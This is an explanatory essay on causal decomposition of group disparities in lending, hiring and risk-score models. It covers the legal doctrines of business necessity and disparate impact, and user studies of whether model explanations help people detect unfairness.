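If the group 0 applicants had belonged to group 1 but kept their ages, they would average one more year in work and 6 more on income, raising their average score from 50 to 58. The formula does not use group membership, so the direct effect is 0 and all 8 points are indirect. The remaining 4 points, from 58 to 62, are spurious.

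Plečko and Bareinboim apply the method to 2018 US census data on government employees, in which men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. The mediators were marital and family status, education, and job information, while age, race, and nationality could produce spurious effects.

| Effect | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | $9,980 | ±$1,049 |
| Indirect | $5,126 | ±$778 |
| Spurious | −$1,675 | ±$955 |

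These add up to $13,431, reasonably close to the gap. (The paper's formula subtracts the spurious effect, which would give $16,781, so the minus sign is probably a mistake.) The largest part of the gap does not pass through any recorded mediator, and Plečko and Bareinboim treat this part as evidence that women were paid less because they were women.

Calling an effect "direct" only means that it doesn't pass through any other variable in the data. If seniority affects pay but the census data don't include it, any difference that arises through seniority counts as direct. Adding a seniority column could therefore shrink the direct effect without changing anyone's salary.

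### Effects that cancel out

The division is especially useful when the overall gap is small. In one of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples, women do better work than men and salaries follow performance, but an executive with an unconscious bias adds a bonus for being male. The two effects cancel, so average salaries are equal and an auditor who looked only at the gap would miss the bias.

Direct effects can also cancel out when averaged across groups. In another example, a company is 20 percentage points more likely to hire a man than a woman among younger applicants, and 20 points more likely to hire a woman among older ones. The average direct effect is zero across all applicants, but 3.6 points in favour of men across female applicants, who are more often young. Only the results by age show how large the discrimination is.

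Fairness training can produce this sort of cancellation. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that, in randomly chosen linear systems, the direct, indirect and spurious effects are almost never all zero in the most accurate linear model with no gap between the groups' average predictions. They also applied three established fairness methods to the COMPAS reoffending data. All three substantially reduced the gap but did not reliably bring the separate effects to zero.

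The sizes of the effects can depend on the order in which an analyst removes them. If being in group 1 helps only people with high incomes, the direct effect is larger when we calculate it with group 1's incomes than with group 0's. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore average the direct and indirect effects over both versions. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) removes the direct, indirect and spurious effects from a model in every possible order and averages the results. It shows that these averages are Shapley values for the effects instead of for features.

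### Giving credit to paths

An indirect effect can combine causal paths that people would judge very differently. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) describes path-specific effects, which measure how far the protected attribute affects the outcome along chosen paths in the causal graph. An analyst might choose only the direct path, or all the paths that pass through postcode.

*Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition* (Pan, Cui and colleagues, 2021) extends this to the whole disparity. Its motivating example is the higher rate of COVID-19 hospitalisation among some ethnic minorities in the United States. One main factor was unequal access to care, which economic status and food insecurity can both affect. A single share for "access to care" would merge these two routes, although each calls for a different public health policy.

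The FACTS method starts with a causal graph and lists every path that could make the protected attribute and the model's output vary together. It leaves out any path on which two arrows point into the same variable, as in group → income ← region. Group and region both affect income in this example, but that doesn't make them vary together. FACTS then uses Shapley values to divide the disparity among the remaining paths.

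FACTS includes both paths that lead out of the protected attribute and paths that begin with an arrow *into* it, such as group ← region → output, where region affects both group and output. It includes both kinds so that the parts add up to the disparity. Earlier path-based methods considered only paths leading out of the attribute, so their parts did not always add up to the disparity.

FACTS can also use a graph in which some arrows have no known direction. It keeps a path if at least one choice of directions lets the path carry the disparity and is consistent with the independences in the data. This is a sensible way to avoid missing a path, but the direction still affects how much of the disparity each path carries. In the lender's case, the path through both features accounts for either 4 points or 2, depending on the direction.

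Path amounts are easier to interpret than feature shares because nobody has to decide which feature on a path to credit. Under the first graph, an analyst can report 4, 4 and 4, and readers can see that two of the paths begin with work history. But the number of paths can grow very quickly. If ten features are all connected and group affects each of them, there are 1,023 paths from group to the score through one or more features. An analyst reporting on a real bank's model would have to combine most of these paths, and would again have to decide how to group them.

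### What the data and the graph must supply

A causal quantity is identifiable if every causal model that fits the assumptions and the data gives the same value for it. The lender's path amounts are not identifiable from the files alone, because two models fit the files but give different amounts.

Plečko and Bareinboim show that an analyst can calculate the average direct, indirect and spurious effects without a full causal graph. The analyst sorts the variables into four sets: the protected attribute, the mediators, the outcome, and variables such as age that are associated with the attribute but do not result from it. A hidden cause may link the attribute to the variables in this last set, but the calculation assumes that there are no other hidden common causes between the sets. Under these assumptions, the analyst can estimate the direct effect by comparing people from different groups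 who have the same values for the mediators and for variables such as age.

They also prove that the arrows among the mediators don't affect the result. In the original lender example, which leaves out age, the mediators are income and years in work. The indirect effect is 12 points whichever of them affects the other. Doubt about that direction makes the lender's feature shares unreliable, but it doesn't affect the broad division. However, the broad division doesn't show how much of the 12 points began with work history.

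The analyst can still put a variable in the wrong set. If the lender's applicants moved to the city because of discrimination elsewhere, and only the younger members of group 0 could move, then group membership helped determine who applied and how old they were. An analyst who treated age as associated with group membership but not affected by it would wrongly label part of this effect spurious.

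Hidden common causes are a more serious problem for human decisions than for a model's outputs. A lender's program reads only its inputs, so no hidden fact about an applicant can affect the score except through them. An analyst can determine whether the program uses group membership directly by running it. A manager setting salaries may respond to many things that no file records, such as confidence in an interview. If these also affect someone's recorded job grade, estimates of both direct and indirect effects can be wrong. Even with a program, the analyst needs assumptions about the world to separate indirect effects from spurious ones.

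Effects on individuals are even harder to estimate. Plečko and Bareinboim describe two causal models of a company's salaries that have the same graph and produce identical data. In one, every employee would have earned the same salary if they had been of the other sex. In the other, many would have earned more or less, although the average change is zero. No dataset contains the same person as both a man and a woman, so a correct graph is not enough to determine what would have happened to a particular applicant if she had been a man. That requires stronger assumptions about how each person would have responded.

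### Working with an uncertain graph

Few analysts can be sure that their graph is correct and that no important common cause is missing. Defenders of causal methods say analysts should therefore report a range instead of a single number. Sensitivity analysis is one way to get a range, because it shows how the answer changes as an assumption becomes less true.

Suppose the lender is confident that more years in work can raise income and that income does not affect years in work, but suspects that a hidden common cause explains some of the correlation. Let b be the true effect of one year in work on income. Group 1's two extra years in work then account for 4 + 2b points of the gap. This is 8 points if the effect of work on income explains the whole correlation (b = 2), and 4 points if the hidden cause explains all of it (b = 0).

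Work history is responsible for more than half the gap only if b is above 1, which means that at least half of the relationship within each group must be causal. Employers and labour economists can debate whether that is likely much more easily than they can debate a whole graph. If the lender also allows that pay may affect experience instead, work history's share could be as low as 2 points.

Even this range of 2 to 8 assumes that the hidden cause pushes income and work history in the same direction. If it raises one and lowers the other, the true effect of experience could be larger than it appears in the data. If b were 3, for example, work history would account for 10 points.

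An analyst can calculate bounds on an effect without any assumption about hidden causes, but they are usually too wide to be much use. Suppose half of all applicants have a long work history. Of these, 60% have a high income, compared with 40% of the others. If everyone had a long work history, between 30% and 80% of all applicants would have a high income, because we know the result only for the half who already have one. If everyone had a short work history, the figure would be between 20% and 70%. A long work history could therefore lower the chance of a high income by 40 percentage points or raise it by 60. For yes-or-no variables like these, such bounds are always 100 points wide and include zero, however many applicants there are. To narrow them, the analyst has to add an assumption. Assuming that a longer work history never reduces anyone's income, for example, would rule out the negative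 values.

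## Who decides which part of a disparity is unfair?

The lender with the 12-point gap can report how much of it comes from income and how much from years in work. To get from that report to a charge of unfairness, someone has to add a moral judgement. The argument for this has three premises:

1. An explanation method reports how much each record, feature or path contributes to a chosen metric.
2. A contribution is unfair only if it breaches a standard for how the decision-maker ought to treat people.
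3. The method does not contain that standard.

If all three are true, the standard has to come from somewhere else.

The first premise restates how the methods work. A model that predicts breast cancer illustrates the second. It flags far more women than men, and sex accounts for nearly all of the gap, but hardly anyone would call that unfair. The third premise holds even though developers often choose a metric such as demographic parity because they think unequal rates are wrong. In that case the developers supplied the standard, and the software would divide a gap between people who applied on Mondays and people who applied on Tuesdays in the same way.

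In *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, Traag and Waltman (2022) define bias as a direct causal effect that is unjustified. They write that whether an effect is justified is an ethical question, which cannot be answered with data. But facts still matter to the answer. For example, if years in work turned out not to predict repayment, the lender would lose its best reason for using them.

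### Choices that come before the scores

An analyst takes a position on several moral questions before computing anything, including which fairness metric to use. In the table of 200 loan applicants at the start, demographic parity held exactly while equal opportunity failed by 20 points, so the choice of metric determined whether there was a gap to explain.

The size of the gap also depends on whom we compare. The lender's gap is 12 points across all applicants. Among people with equal years in work, group 1 still earns $4,000 more on average, and the gap is 4 points. Among people with equal incomes, group 1 has one more year in work, and the gap is 2 points. Among people who match on both, there is no gap. Deck and colleagues point out that many methods for finding discriminatory records recognise discrimination only when two people who differ in nothing but the protected attribute get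 different outcomes. That test would find no discrimination in the lender's decisions.

Matching people on a feature also treats that feature as a permitted reason for different outcomes. Traag and Waltman discuss *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a US case about a company that required a high-school diploma. Race affected people's chances of having a diploma, and the court ruled that the company's business needs did not justify the requirement. An analyst who compared only applicants with diplomas would have missed the disparity caused by the requirement.

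Using equal opportunity also requires trusting the labels, because it compares only people labelled as meriting the loan. If staff wrongly recorded some group 0 borrowers as defaulters, the comparison excludes those borrowers even though the bank wronged them.

### Four answers for one lender

Suppose everyone accepts the lender's first causal graph, in which experience raises pay. Three causal paths then contribute 4 points each to the gap. One runs through years in work, one through years in work and then income, and one through income alone, because employers pay group 0 less for the same experience. The unfair part of the gap is the total from the paths that someone judges impermissible.

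Traag and Waltman judge each causal arrow separately, and one unjustified arrow makes everything downstream of it unfair. In their example, gender affects a researcher's productivity, and productivity affects who gets a faculty position. If the effect of gender on productivity is unjustified, the appointments are unfair with respect to gender, even if it is right to appoint productive people. For the lender, this approach gives the following amounts.

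| What someone judges to be wrong | Unfair part of the gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| Employers pay group 0 less for the same experience | 4 points |
| The lender gives points for years in work | 4 points |
| Group 0 has shorter careers | 8 points |
| The lender gives points for income | 8 points |
| Group 0 has shorter careers and gets less pay for the same experience | 12 points |

Two critics can each count 8 points of the disparity as unfair but object to different parts of it. If one objects to the shorter careers and the other to the use of income, their objections overlap only on the middle path, which accounts for 4 points. The count also depends on the causal graph. If pay affects experience, rather than the reverse, someone who objects only to unequal pay should count 10 points instead of 4.

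The table also combines wrongs by different people. The lender chose to score applicants on income and years in work, but it did not set their wages. Calling 8 points unfair therefore does not settle who should address them.

### Should a short career count against a carer?

The path through years in work is hard to judge when unequal care duties explain the difference. Suppose group 0 consists of women, group 1 consists of men, and the women spent the two missing years looking after children or elderly parents.

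The lender can defend the path by arguing that a long work history predicts repayment, and that people are worse off with a loan they can't repay. The lender did not decide who stays at home, and it treats a man who took two years off the same way. Some of the women may also have wanted to spend those years with their children, and may resent the suggestion that their choice was a result of injustice.

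The counterargument is that a woman who stops working because childcare costs more than her job pays has little choice. These women have already lost wages by doing work that benefits other people, and the lender's formula adds to that loss by making credit more expensive or harder to get. Treating the few men who take time off the same way does little to change this.

The lender's defence also assumes that a short work record predicts the same risk whatever the reason for it, which the lender could check. A person who left work to care for a baby may be a better risk than someone with an equally short record who kept losing jobs. If carers with four years in work repay as often as other people with six, the lender could count years of care as years in work without making worse predictions. Group 0's average would rise from 4 years to 6, and the gap would fall from 12 points to 8. The other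 4 points from shorter careers would remain, because those careers also lowered the women's incomes. In that case there would be little reason to permit the direct path from years to score.

If carers do default more often, the disagreement becomes a moral one about who should bear the cost of care. The case for making the lender bear all of it seems weak to the extent that the lender would pass the cost on to other borrowers. That is a reason to involve the government, but it doesn't make the women's position fair.

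A well-known admissions dispute has the same structure. Plečko and Bareinboim describe data from the University of California, Berkeley, published in 1975, in which the admission rate was 14 percentage points higher for men than for women. They say that using gender directly would clearly be wrong, but that people might accept a difference that arises because men and women apply to different departments. Someone who thinks girls are steered away from certain subjects at school might not accept it.

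### Business necessity in US law

US law separates two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking rule that harms a protected group, even unintentionally. A decision-maker can defend such a rule as a business necessity by arguing that a legitimate purpose requires it despite its unequal results.

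In a disparate-impact case, the person suing must first show a strong causal connection between the practice and the disparity. According to Nixon Peabody's *HUD Rescinds Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026), a law firm's note on housing cases, the defendant must then show that the policy is necessary for a non-discriminatory purpose, but in some courts the person suing can still win by showing that a less discriminatory policy would achieve the same or similar goals.

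In the lender's case, an applicant might show that the formula causes the gap. The lender might reply that years in work predict repayment, and the applicant might then propose counting years of care. The legal argument would be about the lender's own rule, which is the last arrow in the causal graph. A court could find that rule necessary without approving of the reasons women have shorter careers.

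### A doctrine in retreat

Federal agencies have largely turned against disparate-impact liability since an executive order in April 2025 directed them to remove it from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. In December 2025, the Justice Department rescinded its disparate-impact provisions under Title VI, the law on discrimination in federally funded programmes, as the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* reports. The health department did the same in July 2026. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims that August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

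The change that matters most to the lender is in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, another law firm's note, reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test", its term for disparate impact, effective July 21, 2026. The CFPB argues that the Act never allowed disparate-impact claims. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that 50 years of authority from Congress, courts and regulators contradict this. On October 29, two organisations represented by the group filed the second lawsuit to overturn the rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

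Other laws still recognise disparate impact. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which applies to home loans, covers it. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to change how it implements the standard, but a regulation cannot overturn the Court's reading of the Act. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) expects the new credit rule to matter most for credit cards, personal loans, some car loans and some business credit, and notes that state laws are unaffected. Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, reports that fourteen state attorneys general said in September they would keep enforcing civil rights protections.

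A formula with a 12-point gap could therefore expose a mortgage lender to a federal disparate-impact claim, while the current Regulation B has no disparate-impact test for a lender that uses the same formula for unsecured personal loans. That difference comes from the statutes and from who runs the agencies, so nobody could detect it by examining the formula or the applicants' files.

### Business necessity as a list of permitted paths

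Causal researchers have tried to turn the legal idea into something an analyst can test. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, represent business necessity as a list with a 1 for each permitted path and a 0 for each forbidden one. Their rule is:

- along a forbidden path, the effect of the protected attribute on the model's output must be 0;
- along a permitted path, that effect must equal the attribute's effect on the true outcome along the same path.

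The second condition is new, since earlier path-based methods put no limit on the size of effects along permitted paths. Suppose the lender's model predicts the chance of repayment, and shorter careers lower group 0's actual repayment rate by 3 percentage points. If the path through career length is permitted, the model may lower its predictions for group 0 by 3 points along that path, but not by 5.

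If an analyst forbids the direct, indirect and spurious effects, all three must be 0, a condition called causal statistical parity. It is stricter than demographic parity, which can hold when the effects cancel one another out. If the analyst permits all three, the rule leads to predictive parity. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore see the conflict between demographic and predictive parity as a disagreement over which effects to permit, with many possible positions in between. This view makes the disagreement easier to understand, though the metrics remain incompatible.

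They tried the rule on the COMPAS reoffending data, imagining that a court had permitted differences due to age and sex but not direct effects of race or effects through criminal history. The table shows how much being non-white rather than white raises each rate, in percentage points. (The signs of the last two rows are reversed so that all three effects run in the same direction.)

| Effect | Recorded reoffending | COMPAS prediction | Adjusted model |
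|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 | 6.0 | −0.7 |
| Through criminal history and charge | 5.1 | 7.7 | 0.3 |
| Associated with age and sex | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

COMPAS fails the imagined court's test on the first two rows, while the adjusted model passes on all three. But Plečko and Bareinboim call their choice of permitted effects "arbitrary". If the court had permitted criminal history, only the excess over recorded reoffending would have counted against COMPAS in the second row, and that excess is 2.6 points rather than the full 7.7.

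The rule also relies on the labels. Plečko and Bareinboim note that bias in policing may affect people's criminal records. If police also catch non-white reoffenders more often than white ones, some of the 5.1 points reflects police conduct. Because the recorded outcome sets the limit, a court that permitted this path would then let the model reproduce that bias.

### When a cut-off widens a permitted gap

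A permitted difference in predictions can become a much larger difference in decisions. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, imagine a company whose managers hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants. An accurate model that knows only an applicant's gender gives every woman a score of 0.49 and every man a score of 0.51. If the company hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires all the men and none of the women, and the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 100.

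They distinguish two forms of business necessity to deal with this. Under weak necessity, a path may carry the difference that exists in the true outcome, but the cut-off must not add to it. Under strong necessity, the cut-off may add any amount. In their COMPAS example, the imagined court permits the indirect and spurious effects but not the direct one. The cut-off contributes to all three. Its contribution to the direct effect violates the court's ruling, but the court had not said whether a cut-off could add to the other two.

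The hiring example is extreme because everyone of the same sex has the same score, but the lender has a milder version of the problem. Suppose its scores follow a normal distribution within each group. With a cut-off of 56, it approves about 71% of group 1 and 29% of group 0. With a cut-off of 80, it approves about 4% of group 1 and less than 1% of group 0. The groups' average scores are 12 points apart in both cases, but the approval gap falls from about 43 percentage points to 4.

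Weak necessity is hard to meet when decisions must be yes or no. One way to meet it is a lottery in which each person's chance of approval equals their score. In the hiring example, this would barely reduce accuracy, from 51% to 50%. But suppose half of a lender's applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 10% chance. A cut-off would be right 90% of the time and a lottery only 82%, partly because the lottery would reject some of the safest borrowers. A regulator would have to decide whether avoiding a wider gap is worth the loss of accuracy.

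### Do explanation researchers state their standard?

Deck and colleagues reviewed 175 articles and identified seven recurring claims about how explanations help with fairness, including the claim that explanations let people analyse the sources of unfairness. They concluded that such claims were often vague, lacking in moral grounding or beyond what the methods could deliver. They also warned that the developers who produce fairness reports decide what other people see.

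The review began with a search in September 2022 and uses the word "often" rather than a percentage, so it doesn't show how common the problem is now. Causal researchers can also reply that their methods make the moral choice explicit. A judge or an applicant can read and challenge a list of permitted paths much more easily than a single fairness score.

This reply is good but limited. In the original example, the broad division into direct, indirect and spurious effects treats all 12 of the lender's points as indirect, so a critic who uses it can only call all 12 unfair or none. To defend an answer of 4 or 8, the critic needs the detailed graph, and nobody can tell from the lender's files whether that graph is right. Answering the moral question that people most want to argue about may therefore require causal knowledge that nobody has.

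### Personal choice or structural injustice?

Deck and colleagues report a 2020 objection by the computer scientist Reuben Binns to treating a model as fair because it does not use a protected attribute. According to Binns, this assumes that the groups' other features differ because of personal choices and not structural injustice, meaning disadvantages produced by institutions and social arrangements. On this view, a lender that ignores sex but rewards long careers is treating time taken off work to care for others as a free choice.

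Binns is right that the attribute's absence proves nothing by itself. But a lender could agree that care duties are unjust and still deny that it should have to make up for them. That position also needs an argument, especially if the lender profits from the arrangement, but the lender can hold it without believing that the women chose freely. The objection shows that the lender must give a reason for its rule, though some reasons might still succeed.

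### Judging the world by an ideal one

Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton, also writing in 2020, object to what philosophers call ideal theory, which starts from a picture of a just world and counts any departure from it as unfair. In a just world a college wouldn't need to know an applicant's race, so someone reasoning this way may conclude that colleges should ignore race now. Deck and colleagues use standardised tests as an example of the problem. Some applicants can afford coaching and repeat attempts, so the same score may predict different results at college for different groups, and a model that can't use group membership will misjudge some applicants.

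A college can partly test this part of the objection by checking whether equal scores lead to equal results. It also applies to causal methods, but in a different way. These methods don't require a model to ignore the protected attribute, because the model often has to use it to cancel a forbidden path. But they do depend on what would have happened in a better world, one without the unjust path.

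If the lender acts on the answer, it could hurt the people it is trying to help. If employers underpay group 0, cancelling that path adds 4 points to each group 0 applicant's score, as though they earned the wages they deserve, but they would have to repay the loan out of their actual wages. The same correction is easier to defend for a scholarship, since the student doesn't have to repay it. The ideal-theory objection is therefore strongest where a decision's consequences depend on the injustice that the calculation removes.

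Knowing what a just world would look like can still help people recognise an unjust wage gap. The objection is less useful for deciding what a lender should do instead. A lender that adds points for sex or race may commit disparate treatment.

### Can sex or race vary while everything else stays the same?

Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann raised a more basic objection in 2020. A causal graph might show sex affecting care duties and care duties affecting careers. But as Deck and colleagues summarise the objection, what the graph shows as an effect of sex is part of what sex means in that society. If being a woman includes other people expecting you to look after the children, a person who is free of that expectation, and otherwise the same, does not occupy a woman's social position. Asking how the lender would have scored a woman "had she been a man with the same career" would then be confused,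 because it holds fixed part of what we wanted to vary.

Traag and Waltman ask whether a man's clothes or hairstyle should change when we imagine him as a woman. They say they have no definitive answer, but argue that people do reason about the effects of race and gender, and that abandoning the research would be a mistake. They add that the interdisciplinarity of a scientific paper raises the same difficulty, since nobody can change it without changing the paper's topic or writing style.

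Researchers can avoid much of the problem by varying what a decision-maker perceives, for example by sending employers identical job applications under men's and women's names and comparing the replies. Only the name changes, so nobody has to imagine the same person with a different sex. This gives good evidence of how employers respond to the name, although a name can also suggest class or age.

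But we would learn nothing about the lender's 12-point gap from an experiment like this. The formula never receives a name or a sex, so changing either would leave every score the same. The gap comes from differences in people's lives that built up long before they applied.

For those differences, an analyst can ask about something more specific than sex, such as what would happen to women's careers if childcare were free or if employers paid men and women equally. Governments can change these things, and economists can study the effects. I think this answers the objection for the care path, because the analyst can then estimate the effect of care duties on careers without having to imagine a woman's male counterpart. However, the analyst can no longer claim that the result is "the effect of sex". The objection still applies fully to claims about what would have happened to a particular applicant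 if she had been a man.

### Does the cause have to matter?

A government might want to narrow a gap in lending without deciding which part of it is unfair. People who can't borrow find it harder to buy a home or start a business, and that harm is the same whether the gap came from prejudice, care duties or chance. Some US lenders have run special-purpose credit programmes to address documented disparities. Rouzer reports that the 2026 credit rule prohibits some types of these programmes, so the law is also in dispute.

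This reasoning avoids the argument about blame, but it still needs a moral standard. Anyone who uses it must explain why the gap between men and women deserves attention when a gap between Monday's and Tuesday's applicants does not, and whether lending less to men would be an acceptable way to close it. The cause also matters to the choice of remedy, because a wage law would do little about a gap caused by care duties. If the gap is worth narrowing whatever its cause, that gives no reason to call income or years in work the source of an injustice.

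## What happens when people act on these explanations?

People who read the results of an explanation method, such as a judge with a risk score or a regulator with a chart of the features in a lender's model, have to decide for themselves what is fair. Researchers have tested how well people do this. Some developers also act directly on the feature scores by removing the highest-scoring feature.

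### Which explanations help people notice unfairness?

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked 160 online workers in the United States to judge a model that predicted reoffending from the COMPAS data, with race among its inputs. Each worker saw six defendants and rated, from 1 to 7, how fairly the software had made each prediction. The predictions came with one of four styles of explanation:

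- Influence: how heavily the model weighs each feature, in plus and minus signs.
- Demographic: for each feature, the percentage of similar past defendants who had the predicted outcome.
- Sensitivity: which changes to this defendant's features would reverse the prediction.
- Case: how many past defendants had identical features, and what percentage of them had the predicted outcome.

Influence and demographic explanations describe the whole model, while sensitivity and case explanations justify a single prediction.

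The workers could notice unfairness in the model as a whole or in particular cases. Some workers judged a model that was trained on the raw data and treated being African American as a sign of higher risk. The others judged a model trained on altered data, and in that model the effect had almost disappeared. Each worker's six defendants included two borderline cases, for whom the raw-data model would have reversed its prediction if their race had been different.

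On average, workers rated the raw-data model as less fair than the altered one, and the borderline predictions as less fair than the rest. Explanations of single predictions exposed the borderline cases better than explanations of the whole model did. The clearest difference was between sensitivity and influence explanations, which makes sense because workers could read in a sensitivity explanation that a defendant would have got a different prediction if he had been white. No style of explanation was clearly better at exposing the bias of the whole model.

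People's fairness ratings depended heavily on their existing views. About a third of the workers thought it was fair to use race, or had no objection, and they did not rate the raw-data model as less fair. Sensitivity explanations lowered the ratings of race-dependent predictions only among people who already objected to using race. This pattern became statistically significant only after Dodge and colleagues added prior views to the analysis, so it needs to be replicated. Workers who trusted machine learning in general gave higher ratings, especially when they saw an explanation of the whole model. Prior beliefs also affect which explanations people like. In about 19% of the comments in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), people based their preference on whether the explanation mentioned features they already considered critical or unnecessary.

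Every worker in the Dodge study saw an explanation, so the study can compare the four styles but can't show that people judge fairness better with an explanation than without one.

### Does more information help?

A recent experiment suggests that acting on these explanations can make things worse. For *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts that black men will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. It is right 93.7% of the time, while predicting that everyone will pass would be right 94.8% of the time.

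Eighty-three people, in three groups, saw eight of the model's predictions. The first group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had built the model. The second also saw accuracy figures. The third saw all of this, plus profiles of three similar candidates and charts comparing the candidate with others. Everything on the screen was true, but nothing showed that the model used only race and gender.

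The third group followed the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two. In the first group, 12 of 28 people commented on a problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the groups that saw more. Nobody fully worked out how the model made its predictions. The groups' answers about gender bias and overall bias did not differ significantly, but the first group rated the model as less fair on race.

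This finding only partly agrees with that of Dodge and colleagues. Both studies suggest that general information about a model can reassure people. But the sensitivity explanations in the earlier study named race when race decided the prediction, whereas the extra material in the later one did not show what the model used. An explanation seems to help people notice unfairness when it names a feature they object to, and other details may distract them from looking for such a feature.

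People can miss a model's bias when it works through a proxy feature. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked people to predict whether borrowers would repay on time, with help from a model biased against women. Charts of each feature's contribution helped people notice the bias when the model used gender, but not when it used the borrower's university as a proxy and marked down women's colleges. In both cases, the charts made people agree more with the biased predictions, so their own decisions became less fair. In the proxy case, people noticed the bias more and decided more fairly once the researchers told them that the model was biased and which universities were associated with women.

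Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 people to make imaginary parole decisions in three conditions, whose order varied between participants: alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a chart of how much each feature contributed to the AI's bias. For each person, they measured the gap between the shares of black and white candidates refused parole, regardless of which share was larger. The last column below gives the average gap for someone who decides every case by flipping a coin.

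| Condition | Decisions per person | Average gap | Gap from coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 8 | 27.1 points | 27.3 points |
| AI advice | 16 | 18.8 points | 19.6 points |
| AI advice and bias chart | 32 | 14.4 points | 14.0 points |

A gap measured this way shrinks as people make more decisions, because chance differences average out. The improvement is almost exactly what chance alone would produce. Daish and colleagues simulated the effect of the unequal numbers of decisions beforehand and found it was not significant, but because the improvement is so close to what chance would produce, the study is weak evidence that the charts made anyone fairer. The charts also came from a random number generator, so they contained no real information about bias.

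### Dropping the feature that scores highest

A developer can drop a high-scoring feature and retrain the model, instead of showing the scores to decision-makers or removing or reweighting training records. Deck and colleagues found several papers that recommend this when an explanation method shows that a model relies on a sensitive feature. However, the remaining features may take over the dropped feature's role.

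At the lender with the 12-point gap, income accounts for 8 of the points, so it is the obvious feature to drop. Suppose the lender got its formula by fitting a linear model to its repayment records. The records also include rent, which got a weight of zero because it adds nothing once income is known. But rent predicts income well. Estimates of income from rent are typically off by about $3,600, and the errors are unrelated to group or years in work.

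When the lender drops income and refits the model, the best formula becomes 0.8 times the income estimated from rent, plus 2.48 times years in work, plus a constant. The table shows how the gap divides among the features, using the same group averages and correlations as before.

| Features available | Income | Rent | Years in work | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, rent and years | 8 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
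| Rent and years | | 6.4 | 5.0 | 11.4 |
| Years only | | | 8.8 | 8.8 |

Dropping income, the feature responsible for two-thirds of the gap, narrows the gap by only about 5%. Income's share is now zero, so a developer who checked only that number would think the repair had worked. The typical applicant's score is also off by about 3 points.

The lender could drop rent too, but that would harm some of the people it wants to help. A group 0 applicant with four years in work and an income of $60,000 scored 60 + 2 × 4 = 68 under the original formula. A model that uses only years in work gives her about 52, because it scores her like everyone else with a short career. If the lender also drops years in work, the gap disappears, but only because every applicant gets the same score.

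### When removing group information backfires

Some developers would first remove group membership from the model's inputs. Deck and colleagues warn that this can harm the group it is meant to protect when a feature predicts the outcome differently in different groups, which is called differential validity. Their example is an admissions test that only some applicants can afford to retake.

Suppose a college predicts students' college results on the same scale as the admissions test. Coaching and repeat attempts raise the best test scores of applicants from group 1 by 100 points but don't improve their results at college. Applicants from group 0 take the test once. Among applicants who score 1,200, those from group 0 perform at the 1,200 level at college, and those from group 1 perform at the 1,100 level.

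If the two groups are equally common at that score, a model that doesn't use group membership will predict 1,150 for all of these applicants. A college that requires a prediction of at least 1,175 will reject them all. If the model had used group membership, the college would have admitted the applicants from group 0, who are qualified.

An explanation could easily lead a reviewer to the wrong conclusion here. It would show that an admitted applicant from group 0 would have been rejected if she had belonged to group 1, which is the kind of statement that the workers in Dodge's study objected to. The statement is true, but the reviewer can't tell from it whether the model uses group membership to correct a misleading score or to favour one group for no good reason.

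The correction doesn't always help the worse-off group. If the test overstated how well group 0 would do at college, a model that knew applicants' groups would lower its predictions for group 0. A better solution in this example is to record how many times each person took the test and whether they had coaching. That would also give the right prediction for a group 0 applicant who did have coaching, and the college wouldn't have to treat anyone differently because of their group.

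### Explanations can be less accurate for some groups

Many explanation methods approximate a complicated model with a simpler one that people can read. An explanation's fidelity is how closely the simple model matches the original, measured, for example, by the percentage of people for whom the two give the same output. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured fidelity separately for different groups.

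One method they tested, LIME, fits a simple linear model around each person's case. The table shows, in percentage points, how far fidelity for the worst-served group fell below the overall average.

| Prediction | Groups | Neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 21.4 | 2.0 |
| High income (Adult) | Men and women | 6.9 | 0.8 |
| Reoffending | Two racial groups | 0.9 | 0.1 |
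| Death in intensive care | Men and women | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The problem was serious for two of the neural networks and small elsewhere. Logistic regression probably did better because a linear explanation suits a model that is nearly linear. SHAP had no fidelity gap when it used every feature, because the shares it assigns to features always add up to the model's output. Gaps appeared when the researchers kept only some features to make the explanations easier to read. The group with the worst explanations was not always the smallest.

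Giving extra weight to the cases that LIME's simple models got wrong reduced the gaps for three of the four neural networks. Balagopalan and colleagues also simulated law school admissions and estimated that unequal fidelity could cause more than 200 wrong decisions a year among 60,000 applicants. They took their assumptions about how people respond to explanations from a study of a different task, so the figure is only illustrative.

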